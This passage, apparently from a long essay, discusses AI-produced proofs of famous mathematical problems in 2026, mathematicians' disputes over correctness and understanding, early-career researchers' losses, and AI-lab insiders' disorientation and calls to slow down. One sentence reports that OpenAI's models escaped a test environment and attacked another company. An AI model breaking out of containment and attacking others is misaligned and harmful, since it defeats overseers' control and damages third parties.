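The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that people had gained new ideas, because nobody could solve one without them. Now, they say, AI can supply the solution without the ideas. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compares this to dropping someone on the summit of Everest by air.

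Gowers refused to sign because many mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems and treat understanding as a means to that. If he is right, how much people lose depends on what they liked about the job. Those who love solving problems have already lost a good deal, but those who want to know why something is true have more to read than ever.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disputes that AI is doing anything new to mathematical understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points to the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that took decades, fills thousands of pages, and can't be fully absorbed by any one person. He writes that a whole community may have to work through what an AI produces, as it did with that proof.

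At a Stanford symposium in the spring, Tao proposed counting a proof as a success once somebody "can give a talk about it and take questions", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). This practical test is close to asking whether patient explanation still works, and it separates whether a result is correct from whether anyone understands it. The largest claims of 2026 look very different on those two questions.

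| Result | Is it correct? | Do people understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved, May | Specialists accept it | Yes, others reused the method within a week |
| Navier–Stokes problem, 8 September | Probably, but the computer-checked version and the paper differ | Mathematicians are still trying to follow it |
| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | About half came out without full verification | Some, though experts found others unintelligible |
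| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, 26 October | Outsiders can't check it, because OpenAI has withheld the 1,147 pages | No |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Not yet verified | Not yet, at roughly 250,000 pages |

OpenAI translated its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one people have been reading. If he is right, a mathematician could be sure that a proof exists and still spend weeks studying a paper that doesn't contain it.

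The 722 manuscripts cover 372 groups of results. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and a company representative said that about half the results had appeared without full verification. One senior academic tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. The colleague recounts this in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

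Mathematicians may fail to follow a proof because it is badly written or wrong, rather than because its ideas are beyond human minds. The unverified results therefore can't count as evidence that mathematicians have lost understanding. Most of the verified results can't either, because nobody has yet tried patiently to explain them and failed. People did work through the unit distance result, and they found they could use it.

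Mathematicians describe a situation that is better called a backlog. OpenAI said that an average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so the 372 groups would have taken roughly 1,100 hours, excluding the problems the model failed to solve. If one specialist needed three months to digest each group, which is only a guess, the same batch would take 93 years of human work. Several hundred specialists could finish it in a few months, but they could not keep up if a batch of the same size arrived every month. A backlog that keeps growing would in practice be a loss of understanding for anyone who needs the results now.

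### Careers in the backlog

Older mathematicians are secure enough to treat this as a question about the purpose of their subject, but younger ones have more immediate problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that the October release had wiped out whole research programmes of people early in their careers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*. Vamsi Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science says much the same in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, and adds that these researchers had little time to adapt. Like the handloom weavers, they had made a sensible choice on the evidence available, but the weavers' trade took decades to collapse.

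Some of the anger is over alleged conduct that people would also resent in a human rival, even if progress were slow. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes themselves and alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Two days after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called it a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

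Others were excited. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that one of the claimed results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". Abhishek Saha, a professor in London, spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken weeks, and felt like a conductor who no longer had to play every instrument.

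Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* reports that Tao was "on a war footing" and doing very little mathematics. He may have been overloaded, or he may have judged that campaigning was more urgent. At a meeting in London on 29 October, a journalist noticed nostalgia for early 2026, when people still led mathematics without competition. People who are nostalgic for a time only months earlier have a sense of rupture.

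### Vertigo inside the laboratories

If the people closest to a change find it smooth, the staff of AI companies should be calmer about AI than anyone else. They see new models first, have the best tools and know roughly what is coming. Brand and Lorrey both expected the world to make sense to people in that position.

Clark is an exception. In his lecture at Oxford in May 2026, he showed a chart of AI scores on more than 40 tests and said that where other people see lines going up, he feels "a sense of vertigo". He asked how to get his "mind right with living through the singularity". He said work at Anthropic changed radically every three or four months, and some people changed roles several times a year. Engineers were building tools to help staff follow what the company's own AI agents were doing. He describes people losing some understanding of what is happening and much of their ability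 to predict how their jobs will change. But he was also delighted that, once he had pointed an AI system at his newsletter's archive, it could make in minutes the kind of chart that used to take him weeks.

Sam Altman was excited when he said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk wrote almost the same words. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts their view with that of Brian Jackson, an industry analyst who wasn't persuaded even after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that month and attacked another company. Jackson said the models had been pursuing a task people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Altman and Musk were labeling the moment, and neither described how his daily life had changed. Altman's remark is also compatible with his essay on a gentle singularity, since he never claimed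 there would be no singularity.

Some of the people nearest the change want it to slow down. Clark said that an elegant slowdown would probably be good if it were possible. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

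Green (2026) reports in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that 42 mathematicians in Britain's national academy of sciences wrote to its president because they were very worried about the speed of AI development. He argued that they could judge that speed independently of the AI companies because they had seen it in their own subject.

A request to slow down doesn't necessarily mean that someone finds the pace disorienting, since they may be worried about what lies ahead. Amodei's request and the Royal Society letter are mainly about danger, and Clark mainly worries that humanity needs time to deal with what is coming. Still, people who found events easy to follow would have less reason to ask for more time. Together with Clark's vertigo, the requests count against the idea that being close to the change makes it feel ordinary.

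Some insiders think progress is slower than the excitement suggests. In October 2025, Karpathy said that artificial general intelligence was about a decade away, yet ten weeks later he felt further behind than ever. A person can expect the transition to take years and still be unable to keep up with current tools. At the Stanford symposium, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said that talk of AI having conquered mathematics was "not quite precise". He spoke before the results of the summer and autumn, so his caution may already be out of date.

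### Who speaks, and what stayed the same around them

Nearly everyone quoted here has something to gain or lose. Companies that sell AI benefit when their leaders describe it as overwhelming, and even a warning can serve as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have used famous mathematical problems to promote their models. Lee's recollection of his defeat appeared on the website of the company that beat him. Mathematicians have jobs and status to defend. Gowers stated that OpenAI had given him free access to models but had never paid him. The most useful statements are probably those that go against the speaker's interest, such as an AI executive's wish for a slowdown or a mathematician's admission that his group's research has lost its point. But even the executive's wish may be self-interested, because a company in the lead can gain if its rivals have to slow down as well.

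Journalists also choose to interview people who are famous and speak well. For ten years Lee has been giving interviews about one week in 2016, while newspapers have printed little from the hundreds of professionals who went on playing. Coda Story interviewed more than a dozen leading mathematicians and found that the crisis was all anyone was talking about. The reporter who also spoke to graduate students at the July congress found a milder mood. The events of the autumn and the choice of interviewees may each explain part of that difference.

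Most importantly, only one part of these people's lives changed. Lee kept his fame and his family, and later became a special professor at a Korean university, because universities still wanted people to teach. A senior mathematician with a permanent post keeps her salary when AI solves her favourite problem. As Clark's vertigo grew over the years, he was also working out what to feed a baby and how to interest a toddler in books.

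A general transition would probably be worse for people's income and plans, since the nurse could not move to another field if machines were overtaking people in all of them at once. Whether it would hurt their pride more is less certain. Lee lost alone and in public, while everyone he knew was still good at their work. Unemployed people in Britain suffered less when more of those around them were also out of work, and being overtaken might hurt less too if it happened to everyone.
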